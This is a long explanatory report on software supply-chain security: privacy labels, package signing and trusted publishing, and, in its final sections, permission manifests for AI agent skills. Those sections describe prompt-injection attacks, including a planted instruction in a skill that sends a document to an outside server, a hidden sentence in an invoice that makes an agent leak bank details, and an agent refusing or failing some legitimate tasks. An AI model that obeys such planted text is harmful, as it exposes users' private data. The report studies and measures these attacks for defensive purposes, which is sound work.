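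Apple did less at first to limit what an approved app could do. Early versions of iOS asked users about access to their location but little else. *Smartphones and Privacy Expectations* (King, 2012) observed that apps on both iOS and Android could copy contact lists and photos directly. Apple and Google relied partly on contracts with developers to prevent misuse. An Android app at least had to declare that it needed access to the contact list. iPhone users got no such notice and had to trust Apple's reviewers to catch any abuse.

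Later in 2012, Apple added prompts for contacts, calendars and photos in iOS 6, three years before Google introduced runtime permissions. Since iOS 10 (2016), developers have also had to write a short explanation for each sensitive request, which the user sees in the prompt. iOS shuts down an app that tries to use the data without an explanation, but it can't check whether the explanation is true.

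### Are self-declared privacy labels accurate?

A permission can stop an app from reading the user's location, but once the app has it, the phone can't control what the developer does with it. Apple tried to address this with privacy labels, which it began to require for new apps and updates in December 2020. A label shows what data an app collects and whether the developer uses it to track people or links it to their identity. Developers fill in the labels themselves, and iOS doesn't block an app from collecting data that its label leaves out. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) cites earlier research that found few developers created labels voluntarily.

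The best evidence on the labels' accuracy comes from *Lalaine* (2022), which analysed the code of 5,102 iPhone apps and ran them to compare their labels with the data they handled. According to the summary in *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023), 67% of the labels were inconsistent with the app's behaviour, and most of the apps did not fully disclose what data they collected or why.

Two other studies support this, though less conclusively. *Honesty is the Best Policy* notes that, among 1,759 apps, 80% of those labeled as collecting no data contained at least one tracking component. An app can contain a component without using it, so some of these labels may have been accurate. Another team compared labels with written privacy policies for 354,725 apps. Of these apps, 29.6% had both, and 88% of those showed possible discrepancies. But developers write both documents, so a mismatch doesn't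 show which one is wrong.

Privacy labels tend to be incomplete, like the tool lists in skills, whereas Android developers tended to request too many permissions. This supports Pandey and colleagues' view that enforcement explains the difference. Developers may also lose business by being honest, since research cited in *Honesty is the Best Policy* found that demand for an app falls when its label discloses sensitive data.

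Lack of enforcement is probably only part of the explanation. A label is also harder to complete than a list of permissions, because the developer has to know what every advertising component sends, to whom and for what purpose. Some of the errors are likely to be honest mistakes.

The labels don't seem to have made developers collect less either. Researchers compared the 1,759 apps before and after Apple introduced labels and concluded that their use of data hadn't changed.

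Google Play has a similar section on data safety, which developers also fill in themselves. Android 14 shows this information in more places, but that doesn't make it more accurate. An agent host would have the same problem if a skill's author promised in the manifest not to keep the user's files. The host could block the skill from reading a folder, but couldn't check what the author did with files already sent to a server. It would be safer to show such promises separately from the limits the host enforces, so that users don't mistake one for the other.

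## Why did most package signing go unused, and what raised its use?

Android requires apps to be signed, but most registries of software packages (reusable code that developers download into their projects) made signing optional, and hardly anyone signed. Many who did sign used keys that nobody else could find, and installers rarely checked signatures. Signing became common where a registry required it or publishing tools did it automatically.

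### What signing a package involves

For many years, authors who signed packages mostly used PGP, an encryption system from 1991. An author creates a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which anyone can use to check signatures. PGP computes a digest of the package and signs it with the private key. The author uploads the package and signature to the registry, and usually sends the public key to a key server, a public directory of keys.

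As with the release-notes skill, a user who wants to check the package also needs a reason to trust the key. Traditional key servers don't help much, because they let anyone upload a key under any name. Some projects publish a list of their signers' keys. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) looked at 30 cases in which a package from the Apache Software Foundation's projects appeared with a new key, and found that the project's own list included the key in 29 of them.

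A registry can also sign packages itself. npm, the main registry for JavaScript, signs every release with its own key, so authors don't have to do anything and users need to know only one key. But users can't detect changes made by the registry or by someone who has broken into it.

If a package has no signature, the installer (the program that downloads packages) can refuse it, warn the user or install it without a warning. The standard installers for JavaScript and Python install it without a warning. Both can compare a download with a digest in the project's lockfile. A match shows that the file hasn't changed since someone recorded the digest, but not who made the file.

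### Signing rates in four registries

*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) provides the best comparison. It covers packages with at least five versions between 2015 and 2023 from Maven Central (the main Java registry), PyPI (the Python Package Index), Docker Hub (container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run) and Hugging Face (AI models). The table gives the results for 2023. The last column is the product of the two before it.

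| Registry | Rule on signing | Signed | Valid, of those signed | Validly signed, of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Required since 2005 | 97.1% | 72.9% | 70.8% |
| Docker Hub | Optional, with a built-in tool | 1.0% | 100% | 1.0% |
| PyPI | Optional until May, then removed | 0.2% | 48.4% | 0.1% |
| Hugging Face | No stated policy | 0.1% | 23.9% | About 0.01% |

The figures cover files on Maven Central and PyPI, labelled image versions on Docker Hub, and individual changes to a model's files on Hugging Face. These different units can't explain the gap between Maven Central and the rest. The difficulty of PGP can't explain it either, because Maven Central and PyPI both used PGP. The few unsigned files on Maven Central mostly came from other registries, whose files it exempts from the signing rule.

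Most invalid signatures on Maven Central had a problem with the key. In 2023, 15.0% of signatures came from keys that had since expired, and 7.3% came from keys that the researchers couldn't find on any of four key servers. Most of the expired keys were still valid when the author signed, so counting them all as failures is harsh. If those signatures counted as valid, the valid share would be roughly 85%.

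Maven's own installer doesn't check these signatures unless the user adds a plugin, so an author whose key has expired may never find out. If the installer required a currently valid signature for every file, it would reject about 29% of the 2023 files. Upgrading wouldn't help much, since only 26.7% of files with expired keys had a newer version signed with an unexpired key. If a format requires signatures but doesn't make hosts check them, the same kind of faults could build up unnoticed until hosts start checking.

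### Rules, tools and attacks

Schorlemmer and colleagues also compared signing rates in the six months before and after particular events to test what had changed package authors' behaviour. In March 2018, PyPI removed the parts of its website that encouraged signing, and its signing rate fell. In September 2019, Docker Hub made information about image versions more visible, and its signing rate rose from early 2020. The researchers found no comparable change after major attacks, including SolarWinds in December 2020, in which attackers hid malicious code in a software company's signed updates. They conclude that registry policy affects signing much more than news of attacks does.

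The comparison of Maven Central with the other registries supports this well, but the tests of individual events are weaker evidence. Docker Hub's signing rate also changed significantly around the time of PyPI's 2018 decision, so the method can pick up unrelated changes. Attackers had broken into Docker Hub in April 2019. If that attack took nine months to affect signing, the test for the attack would miss the effect and the test for the website update would pick it up. The finding on SolarWinds also depends on a strict significance threshold, although any effect was small.

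The evidence on tools is also limited. All signatures on Docker Hub were valid because its signing tool checks each signature when creating it, so a bad one never reaches the registry. This is an advantage over PGP, but few people signed even so.

Authors who had signed once were far more likely to sign again. On Docker Hub, the chance that an image version was signed rose from 2.5% to 88.3% when an earlier version had been signed, and on PyPI it rose from 1.3% to 42.6%. The researchers take this as evidence that getting started is the main difficulty. It could also mean that the few authors who care about security sign everything.

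The researchers recommend that other registries require signatures, noting that the rule doesn't seem to have made Maven Central less popular. But Maven Central introduced its rule in 2005, when it had far fewer packages and users to disrupt. Its success is good evidence for requiring signatures early, but weaker evidence that a registry with a million unsigned packages could start requiring them.

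### How PyPI gave up on PGP

PyPI let authors upload a PGP signature with each file but did little with it. In a Python forum discussion, *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI*, one participant recalled that 4% of uploads had signatures in 2016, compared with 0.3% in 2023.

In May 2023, the security engineer William Woodruff published an audit titled *PGP signatures on PyPI: worse than useless*. Package authors had uploaded about 50,000 signatures in three years, using 1,069 different keys. About 30% of the keys weren't on any major key server, and nearly half of the rest couldn't be meaningfully verified. According to PyPI (2023), this left 36% of the keys usable. PyPI removed support for PGP two days after the audit appeared.

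Hardly anyone lost protection as a result, because most packages had no signature and there was often no usable key for checking the rest. An installer that required signatures would have rejected nearly everything on PyPI.

Python's developers had a second plan that required no work from package authors. Under PEP 458 (a PEP is a formal proposal for changing Python or its tools), PyPI would sign its index of files and digests, and installers would check each download against that index. This would stop someone who controlled a mirror of PyPI from substituting an altered file. It wouldn't show who wrote a package, so a companion proposal, PEP 480, would have added authors' signatures.

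Developers drafted PEP 458 in 2013 and Python's leaders accepted it in 2020, but PyPI still hadn't deployed it by the end of 2024. Although package authors didn't have to do anything, PyPI had to set up and guard new keys, and the maintainers of installers had to write code to verify signatures. Encrypted connections to PyPI already prevented the simplest tampering, so neither group was under much pressure to finish.

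PyPI moved much faster with attestations, the signed provenance records it introduced in November 2024 under PEP 740. PyPI (2024) explains that it checks every attestation during upload and rejects any it can't verify, because so many of the old PGP signatures had turned out to be useless. Engineers at Google and the security company Trail of Bits did much of the work, which took about a year. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) says most authors who already published through PyPI's newer upload system wouldn't have to change anything.

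### Docker's signatures and the users who didn't check them

Docker Content Trust, introduced in 2015, was built into Docker's standard command-line program and managed most of the keys for the publisher. But users had to turn on signature checking. According to Docker's documentation, for someone who hasn't done so, "nothing about how they work with Docker images changes".

Users who did turn checking on could see and run only signed images, about one image version in a hundred in 2023. The setting could also change which version a label referred to. If a publisher signed the version labelled `latest` and later pushed a newer, unsigned one under the same label, users with checking on would get the old version while everyone else got the new one.

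By July 2025, fewer than 0.05% of downloads from Docker Hub used Content Trust. Docker (2025) began to retire it that month and said that nobody was maintaining the underlying software any more. Docker (2026) later announced that it was shutting down the system and its signing service completely.

The low use of image signing bears on Liebowitz and Margolis's argument that people rarely stay with an inferior standard when switching would be worthwhile. Signing an image took little effort, so effort alone doesn't explain why few publishers did it. Publishers gained little from signing because almost nobody checked, and users gained little from checking because almost nothing was signed. Both groups behaved reasonably, which matches the case in the earlier adoption formula where *p* and *q* are both close to zero. It is less clear how much harm this did, because nobody has measured how many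 attacks Content Trust would have stopped if everyone had used it.

The effort of signing probably mattered more for PGP on PyPI. Authors had to create a key, protect it for years and publish it where others could find it, yet users could seldom verify the signatures.

### Replacing keys with the identity of a build service

Sigstore, a free signing service that opened to the public in 2021, removes the need for a long-lived key. Developers prove who they are with an account they already have, such as a GitHub or Google account, and receive a short-lived certificate. People made 46 million signatures with Sigstore in its first 13 months, according to *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025).

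In package registries, the account usually belongs to an automated build and not to a person. Many projects publish through a service such as GitHub Actions, which runs a project's release instructions (its workflow) on GitHub's machines. The steps are roughly these:

1. The author tells the registry which repository and workflow may publish the package.
2. When the workflow runs, the build service gives it a short-lived credential that identifies the repository and workflow.
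3. The registry checks the credential against the author's settings and accepts the upload.
4. Sigstore checks the same kind of credential and issues a certificate that names the repository, the workflow, and the branch or tag. The workflow signs the package's attestation with a new key that goes with this certificate, and then discards the key.

The first three steps are *trusted publishing*, which proves to the registry that an upload is authorised. The credentials last only for a single job, so the project's files contain no publishing password for a thief to steal. The fourth step creates provenance that users can check later.

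PyPI introduced trusted publishing in April 2023. RubyGems followed that December, crates.io (for the Rust language) and npm in July 2025, and NuGet (for Microsoft's .NET) in September 2025. On npm, packages published this way get provenance automatically, according to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025). On PyPI, a project gets attestations by default if it also uses the standard publishing action for GitHub, according to Sigstore.

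A user still has to know which identity to expect. A certificate can prove that a package came from `example-org/release-notes`, but not that `example-org` is the organisation the user has in mind. But a repository's name is easier to recognise than a PGP key's string of digits, and users can often find it on the project's website.

An installer could remember the identity that signed the first version and warn if it changes, much as Android does with keys. Santos-Grueiro tested this on 165 packages with at least two such signatures. Comparing the full identity would have raised an alert for 75.8% of them, mostly because the certificate names the branch or tag, and many projects create a new tag for every release. Ignoring the branch or tag reduced the share to 13.9%. Designers of an agent format that used such certificates would need to specify which part of the identity should stay the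 same, or hosts would warn users about ordinary updates.

Sigstore also concentrates trust. LWN, a news site for open-source developers, notes that it replaces PGP's informal network with central authorities and relies on a handful of identity providers. If one of these providers wrongly vouched for an attacker, the resulting signature would look genuine. Sigstore records signatures in a public log, so a project could discover a signature it didn't make, but only if someone was watching the log.

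### How many packages have provenance now

Estimates of adoption range from 2% to over 50%, mainly because they count different packages. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) counts every package in four registries, including many long-abandoned ones. Santos-Grueiro counted only packages with at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026. In *I audited the top 50 npm packages*, a developer checked the latest versions of the most-downloaded packages in April 2026. For PyPI, *PyPI now supports digital attestations* gives an early count from November 2024, and PyPI (2025) reports on trusted publishing.

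| What was counted | npm | PyPI |
|---|---|---|
| All packages, latest release (2026) | Between 2.0% and 6.6% | Between 2.0% and 6.6% |
| Packages that release regularly (2026) | 43% | 40% |
| Most-downloaded packages | 6 of 50 (April 2026) | 20 of 360 (November 2024) |
| Files uploaded through trusted publishing (2025) | No figure | Over 20% |

Among npm packages that release regularly, 51.4% of the popular ones had provenance, compared with 25.9% of a roughly random selection. The figure for the 50 most-downloaded packages is much lower, probably because many of them are small and finished, and rarely need a new release. A package gets provenance only when its author publishes again, so the most-used packages can take years to get it after a registry changes its tools.

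Only 0.3% of uploads to PyPI had a PGP signature in 2023. Two years later, over 20% of files arrived through trusted publishing, most of them presumably with attestations. Making provenance a by-product of an easier way to publish increased its use more in those two years than optional PGP signing had over many years.

Provenance does not guarantee that a package matches its source code. Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from source and compare the results with the published files. On npm, 73.2% of completed rebuilds matched for packages with provenance, and 52.9% for packages without it. But when the researchers rebuilt the packages with provenance again, this time ignoring the provenance data, the share of all sampled packages they could verify fell by only 1.5 percentage points on npm, and by at most 3.6 points in any registry. Most of the difference between packages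 with and without provenance came from the careful habits of the projects that adopt it.

Rust packages were the easiest to verify, with 87.4% of completed rebuilds matching even without provenance. They consist of source code packed by a standard tool, which can automatically record the commit inside the package. Skills are also mostly source text, so a standard packing tool could probably make them easy to verify in the same way, without extra work from authors.

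### Do installers check the result?

Package installers usually don't check signatures or provenance by default. npm checks provenance when a user runs `npm audit signatures`, as the developer blog Adventures in Nodeland explains, and most users have no particular reason to run it. When PyPI launched attestations, its standard installer, pip, didn't check them. PyPI itself rejects invalid attestations during upload but still accepts files that have none.

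In March 2026, someone took over the npm account of the lead maintainer of axios, a very widely used JavaScript package, and published two malicious versions. npm accepted and distributed them even though, unlike earlier versions, they had not come through trusted publishing.

pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, can catch this kind of change. Since November 2025, it has had an optional rule that refuses a version with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier version of the same package. The rule is off by default, and Santos-Grueiro measured what would happen if people turned it on.

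The rule blocked the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages and 7.6% of a sample of recently updated ones. Version 6.3.1 of the semver package caused 14 of the 16 failures. In 2023, semver's maintainers fixed a security flaw in version 7 and published the fix with provenance. They then copied the fix to version 6 and published that by hand, without provenance. pnpm therefore blocks this legitimate security update as a "possible package takeover". Of the 4,516 public projects that had turned the rule on, 994 had made an exception for this semver release.

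The benefits were moderate. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials and produced 41 malicious releases. The rule would have flagged 17 of those releases, all in the five attacks on packages that already had provenance or attestations. Attackers could have gotten 15 of the 17 past the rule by adding their own provenance, because the rule checks whether evidence is present, not whether it names the right repository. In a wider count of 1,654 attacked npm packages, only 17.5% had provenance or a trusted publisher before the attack.

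Refusing any release less than a day old would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases, because the registries typically removed them within hours. This delay requires no signatures and no work from package authors. It relies on someone else finding the malware before the delay ends, which usually happens, so it would be less effective against an attack that stays hidden. Recent versions of pnpm apply a one-day delay by default, although they accept a newer release if no older one meets the version requirement.

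### How the npm worms changed the rules

In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm. From infected machines, it stole publishing tokens, which are long-lived passwords that automated tools use. It then used the tokens to publish infected versions of the victims' packages. GitHub, which runs npm, removed more than 500 compromised packages.

npm had introduced trusted publishing two months earlier, and GitHub had meant to let its use "grow organically". In GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025), the company said that attackers weren't waiting and that it would restrict the other ways to publish. Attacks may not persuade many authors to sign, as Schorlemmer and colleagues found, but this one persuaded a registry to change the rules for authors.

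| When | Change at npm |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | New publishing tokens expire after 90 days at most |
| December 2025 | All old-style permanent tokens stop working, and new packages require a second login factor by default |
| May 2026 | Authors can choose to hold each release until a person approves it with a second factor |
| July 2026 | Tokens that skip the second factor can no longer manage accounts or packages |
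| September 2026 | A held release must pass a malware scan before anyone can approve it |
| October 2026 | Trusted-publishing settings expire if nobody uses them within 48 hours |
| January 2027 (planned) | Tokens that skip the second factor can no longer publish directly |

GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) gave mid-November 2025 as the first deadline for ending the old tokens. GitHub revoked them on December 9, according to its *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025). It also had to temporarily restore an old login method because older versions of Yarn, another installer, depended on it. According to heise's *After major attack*, GitHub originally planned to limit publishing tokens to seven days but settled on a 90-day limit, with seven days as the default.

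This was still far quicker than the changes to Chrome's manifest or Android's permissions, which each took about eight years. GitHub changed only who could publish new versions, so packages already on npm still installed as before. GitHub also controlled every upload, while enforcement by installers would have needed several separate projects to cooperate.

The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many major JavaScript projects, judged the early version of trusted publishing not yet ready for critical packages and thought it wouldn't have stopped Shai-Hulud. Authors had to set it up by hand for each package, and some maintain hundreds. Even after setup, publishing with a token still worked, and an attacker who took over an account could change the settings or turn them off.

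GitHub has since dealt with much of this. Authors have been able to configure many packages at once since February 2026, according to *Rok po Shai-Hulud* (Heglas, 2026), a Czech review of the year's changes. Changing the trusted-publishing settings now requires a second login factor, so a stolen token isn't enough to change them (GitHub, *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens*, 2026). A package can also have several publishing workflows, so authors have less need to keep a token for special cases (GitHub, *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm*, 2026).

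Attackers responded by targeting the build process, as with TanStack in May 2026. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers had sent through the projects' own trusted publishers, and pnpm's rule would have flagged none of them. In August, attackers published ten malicious versions of another package, all with valid provenance (Socket, 2026, *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack*). *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a similar case in September. Trusted publishing has also had flaws, one of which exposed more than 1,500 packages (Adebayo, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*).

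Holding each release until a person approves it is a better defence against a hijacked build, because the attacker also needs the author's second factor. But the author has to notice that something is wrong with a release that comes from the project's usual workflow.

Provenance can help investigators after an attack it didn't prevent. When attackers compromised the Python package Ultralytics in December 2024, they released the first malicious versions through the project's own workflow and later ones with a publishing token that nobody had revoked. Martin-Jones, in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, says that attestations let responders audit what had happened. The later versions had none, so investigators could tell the two routes apart.

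### Go's checksum database

The Go programming language has a system that protects most users without requiring authors to sign anything. An author publishes a module by labelling a commit in a public repository with a version number. The first time anyone requests that version, a database run by Google fetches the code and records its digest in a public log.

Since Go 1.13, released in 2019, the `go` command has consulted this database by default. When a project first uses a version of a public module, the command compares the digest of the downloaded code with the one in the database. If they differ, or if the command can't reach the database, it stops with an error. Otherwise, it saves the digest in the project's own files and checks later downloads against it. Users can turn the check off, and companies routinely do so for private modules, whose names they don't want to send to Google.

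The log is append-only, and its structure lets outsiders detect whether Google has altered an old entry or shown different digests to different people. Users therefore don't have to rely entirely on Google's honesty, as they would with an ordinary signature from a registry.

In the adoption formula, *p* was close to 1 for public Go modules from the start, and *q* rose as people updated a single program. PEP 458 had a similar advantage in theory, but the Go team controlled both the database and the installer and released them together.

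The database proves less than a signature. It shows that everyone who asks for version 1.2 of a module gets the same code, but not who wrote the code or whether it is safe. If an author or an attacker later changes version 1.2, the `go` command rejects the altered copy. But if an attacker takes over an account and publishes a malicious version 1.3, the database records its digest like any other, so this system would not have stopped the npm worms.

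A registry could record digests of skills in the same way, so that nobody could change a published version unnoticed. The SKILL.md header has no version field, so the registry would probably have to identify each version by its git commit.

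## Can a permission manifest bind software written as instructions to a model?

A skill works partly by changing what a model decides to do. A permission manifest can list the files, programs and network addresses a skill may use, and the host can block everything else. Within those limits the model still chooses what to read, write and send, and an attacker's text can influence those choices. A manifest can limit the damage from a bad skill, but it can't ensure that the agent does only what the user wanted.

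### Which extension caused an action?

Android can identify which app is trying to read the contact list because each app runs under its own user account. A host could track the scripts in a skill folder in a similar way by running them as separate processes. The instructions in SKILL.md are harder to track because the model reads them along with the user's request, other skills and any files and web pages the task involves, and then calls one of the host's own tools. If the call is a request to read a file, the host carries it out with the agent's own access, and nothing in the request identifies the text that prompted it.

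Suppose a developer has loaded the release-notes skill and a software deployment skill, and the agent tries to read a cloud password. The deployment skill may need it, or an attacker may have added a sentence to the release-notes skill asking for it. If the host allows whatever either skill declares, the release-notes skill gains access to the password. If it allows only what both declare, the deployment skill stops working.

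The host could instead give each skill to a separate subagent, an agent that handles part of the task with its own permissions. The host could then trace each call to the subagent that made it. But a subagent has to report its results, and the report is more text that can influence the main agent.

In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether skills that are harmless alone can cause harm when combined. They used sandboxed tasks and counted a trial as harmful only if it changed something in the simulated environment. In one set of tasks, the first skill found a target and the second acted on it. Almost no trials ended in harm when the agent used either skill alone, but 33.6% did when it used both. In another set, a security-review skill produced an endorsement that made a risky action look legitimate, and more than 96% of trials ended in harm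 on four of the five models. In the third set, the models sometimes treated advice as approval, and the share of risky requests they approved rose from 15.7% to 27.0%.

A permission list can't do much to stop a misleading endorsement, because the reviewing skill only has to produce text. The host could still block the risky action without identifying which skill led the model to attempt it.

### What SkillGuard stopped and what it missed

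SkillGuard, built by Pan and colleagues, is the most direct test so far of a manifest for skills. It checks each tool call before the host runs it. If the call is a shell command, a second model reads the command and any script it uses, and infers which permissions they need. In one test, a document-editing skill contained an attacker's instruction to run `file_backup.py`, which would have sent the document to an outside server. The manifest didn't include permission to post data to the web, so SkillGuard blocked the script.

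Pan and colleagues also checked whether their list of permissions was broad enough for real skills. In 1,260 skills from a marketplace, they found 1,408 mentions of things an agent should act on, such as files, web pages and software packages. Their list had a category for all but one (99.93%). But SkillGuard prevented only about half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The table shows how many of 50 attacks of each kind succeeded with and without SkillGuard.

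| Agent and model | Attacks that blended in | Obvious attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39 → 27 | 28 → 18 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 12 → 3 | 24 → 7 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 2 |
| All three (150 runs of each kind) | 53 → 31 | 55 → 27 |

The two results are compatible because naming a resource doesn't separate good uses of it from bad ones. One attack that got through was an instruction for an email skill to forward every message in the inbox to another address. Forwarding them needed the same permissions as sending an ordinary email. Another was an instruction for a document skill to replace politically sensitive words, which needed only permission to read and write files.

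Pan and colleagues suggest that manifests should list the web domains a skill may contact. That would stop a skill from sending data to an unfamiliar server. It probably wouldn't stop the email attack, because the forwarded messages would go through the same email service as legitimate ones. The host would also need to limit recipients. No permission would help with the altered document unless the host could judge the edits themselves.

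All three agents faced the same attacks with the same manifests, but Gemini CLI accounted for 27 of the 31 blended attacks that succeeded. The manifests therefore seem to have left more than half of the 50 blended attacks possible, and the other two agents did better largely because of how they and their models behaved. Claude Code refused suspicious instructions more often or stopped to ask, but it also failed more of the legitimate tasks, so some attacks may have failed because it couldn't finish them.

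The test may understate the protection that manifests give, because the researchers automatically approved every request that a manifest declared, and a careful user might have refused some of them. It may also overstate the protection, because the researchers wrote the manifests themselves after studying the harmless version of each skill. A malicious author would write their own manifest and could declare permission to post to the web for "backups". The results therefore apply best when an attacker has changed a skill's instructions but can't change its manifest, for example because the host has stored the version that the user approved.

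SkillGuard also blocked some legitimate work, reducing the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed from 87.1% to 80.6%. All of the loss was on Codex CLI, which completed 32 of 41 tasks instead of 40. The likely cause is permissions missing from the manifests, even though two researchers inspected each skill and could run it before writing its manifest, which is probably more care than most skill authors would take.

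### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

SkillGuard records which skill declared each permission, but it checks actions against one list for the whole session. If a user loads two skills, a permission declared by one also appears to cover actions prompted by the other. This matters because some permissions are dangerous only in combination.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three abilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Models follow instructions they find in content, and they can't reliably tell the user's instructions from an attacker's because both reach the model as one sequence of tokens. For example, an attacker could email an agent and ask it to forward the user's password-reset messages. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol conclude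 that risk is a property of the session, because users routinely combine tools from several servers. The risk of a tool that searches email therefore depends on what else the agent can do.

In an invented example, a skill called `expense-summary` adds up the invoices in a folder, and its manifest declares no network access. A second skill, `currency-rates`, looks up exchange rates on any website, and its manifest declares no file access.

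| | Private data | Untrusted content | Outside communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| `expense-summary` alone | Yes | Yes, in suppliers' invoices | No |
| `currency-rates` alone | No | Yes, on web pages | Yes |
| Both in one session | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A small company installs both skills so that the agent can convert foreign invoices. One supplier's invoice contains a hidden sentence that tells the agent to get the correct rate from a web address and to add the bank details from the other invoices to the end of that address. The agent reads the other invoices, which `expense-summary` permits, and opens the address, which `currency-rates` permits. The host detects only two permitted actions, and the supplier's server logs the bank details.

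Both declarations were true and neither skill was malicious. The attack would have failed if `currency-rates` had declared only the address of one exchange-rate service. Specific declarations therefore make bad combinations less likely, but a skill for general web research couldn't be that specific.

The release-notes skill can have all three abilities by itself. It reads descriptions of code changes, which anyone can submit on a public project, and it can post to GitHub with the developer's token. If that token also gives access to private repositories, an outsider could submit a change and use its description to instruct the agent to copy private code into a public comment. Willison describes a very similar attack on GitHub's own MCP server. The skill's illustrative manifest lists the token but not the repositories it gives access to, so a reviewer couldn't tell from the manifest whether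 the skill was exposed to this attack.

### How often do safe skills combine badly?

*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) checked 1,520 skills from ClawHub for ten forbidden combinations of abilities. The researchers' software searched each skill for signs of eight abilities, such as reading files or contacting the network. More than half of the skills (869) contained a forbidden combination on their own. The other 651 form 211,575 possible pairs, and 22.25% of these pairs contained a forbidden combination when the researchers added the two skills' abilities together.

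Most of those warnings were false, because the software reacted to words as well as code. A human reviewer, helped by two models, examined 200 of them. After weighting for how common each combination was, the researchers estimate that 18.2% of the warnings identified real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). If warnings about the same pair tend to be right or wrong together, about 4% of all the pairs would be risky.

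Four percent is still a lot for someone with many skills. Twenty skills form 190 pairs, so a person who chose 20 of the 651 at random could expect about eight risky ones. Real users don't choose at random and may well prefer skills that work together, which could raise or lower the number.

Whether a risky pair leads to harm depends heavily on the model. Wang and colleagues asked six models to download and run a script, changing only the skills the models were given. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, and in 11 of 18 with a pair of skills that together had the necessary abilities. This suggests that the skills didn't cause the models to comply, but because the request came openly from the user, the test doesn't show how the models would respond to an instruction hidden in an invoice.

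Harm may be possible even without skills, because many hosts give the model a shell that can read files and contact the network before the user has installed anything. The MCP maintainers point out that a single planted instruction can make an agent with an unrestricted shell leak data, whether the shell came from an extension or from the host. Limiting skills in such a host does little unless the host also restricts its own tools.

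### What is necessary depends on the task

An author has to write a manifest before knowing what any user will ask for. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill that analyses a code repository, collects information about the user's machine and sends a report to a preset address. This is appropriate if the user asks for a report that includes the machine's details and wants it shared. If the user asks only for a local summary of risky changes, collecting the details and sending the report exceed the request. A manifest that allows these actions for the first task also allows them for the second.

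Wu and colleagues count an action as excessive if the user's request didn't authorise it or if the agent could complete the task without it. To test the second condition, they remove the action and run the task again. They found at least one excessive action in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, or 9.6%. This figure covers much more than malicious skills. Many of the 6,590 may behave properly in most tasks, since an action can be excessive in one task and necessary in another. The results also depend on language models, which wrote the test tasks and judged the outcomes.

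To fix a skill, SkillScope rewrites it so that an excessive action happens only under a stated condition, such as a request to send a report. In tests this reduced excessive actions by 88.56%, and the agent still completed all the legitimate tasks. The condition usually includes a sentence in SKILL.md that the model has to interpret, so the fix is partly a hint to the model and partly a change to the code. It should work well for carelessly written skills, but an attacker who can plant text in the session might convince the model that the condition has been met.

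Overly broad permissions matter more because models often choose a more powerful skill than a task needs. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on tasks involving email, online shopping and files. In the first test, the models chose one of 20 skills for each of 600 requests. A narrow skill was always sufficient, but broader ones often covered the request too. Depending on the model, 35.5% to 52.7% of the choices were failures, nearly all because the model chose a more powerful skill than necessary. In the second test, the models received a skill's full instructions and chose tools to carry out 1,543 requests. They failed 45.2% to 66.6% of the time.

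The second set of figures is probably too high. Li and colleagues counted any tool outside their reference answer as excessive, even if it was no more powerful than the right one, and they counted empty or unreadable answers as failures. They also deliberately made the broader tools more convenient and never told the models to prefer the narrowest option. But ordinary users don't give that instruction either, and convenience is a common reason to choose a powerful tool. Newer models may do better, but failures reached 96% when requests came close to a skill's written limits, so a sentence about scope in SKILL.md is a poor replacement for a limit that the host enforces.

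A host could enforce narrower limits if it knew what each task needed, and *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes how to train a main agent to work this out for its subagents. A record of a successful run shows which files an agent opened, but not which ones it needed. The steps in a skill are a better guide, because they often name the tools and files for each stage. The researchers turned skills into practice tasks, had a model carry out the tasks with subagents, and trained other models on the 2,871 runs that passed a check.

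For the larger of two models, the precision of the permissions it gave to subagents rose from 59.9% to 73.3% for tools and from 35.4% to 59.5% for files and folders. The model also completed 56.6% of its tasks, up from 45.0%, despite the tighter limits. If precision is read as the share of granted access that was appropriate, about two fifths of the access to files and folders was still unnecessary. The method produces a trained model, so a reviewer has no list to inspect before installation. It also depends on the skills used in training being trustworthy. If one of them listed "read the login keys" as a step, the model would learn to treat such access as normal.

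### What a proof leaves out

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents SkillFortify, a tool meant to prove that a skill stays within its manifest by analysing the skill without running it. If the analysis finds that the skill can't reach anything beyond what it declares, the tool issues a certificate that other software can check. The guarantee holds only "within the modelled domain", and its attacker model assumes a perfect sandbox.

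Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify on 540 skills, half of them malicious. It raised no false alarms and, judging by its reported scores, caught 250 of the 270 malicious skills. The most sophisticated part of the analysis, which follows data through the code, found nothing that simple pattern matching had missed, so the score is weak evidence for the value of the proofs.

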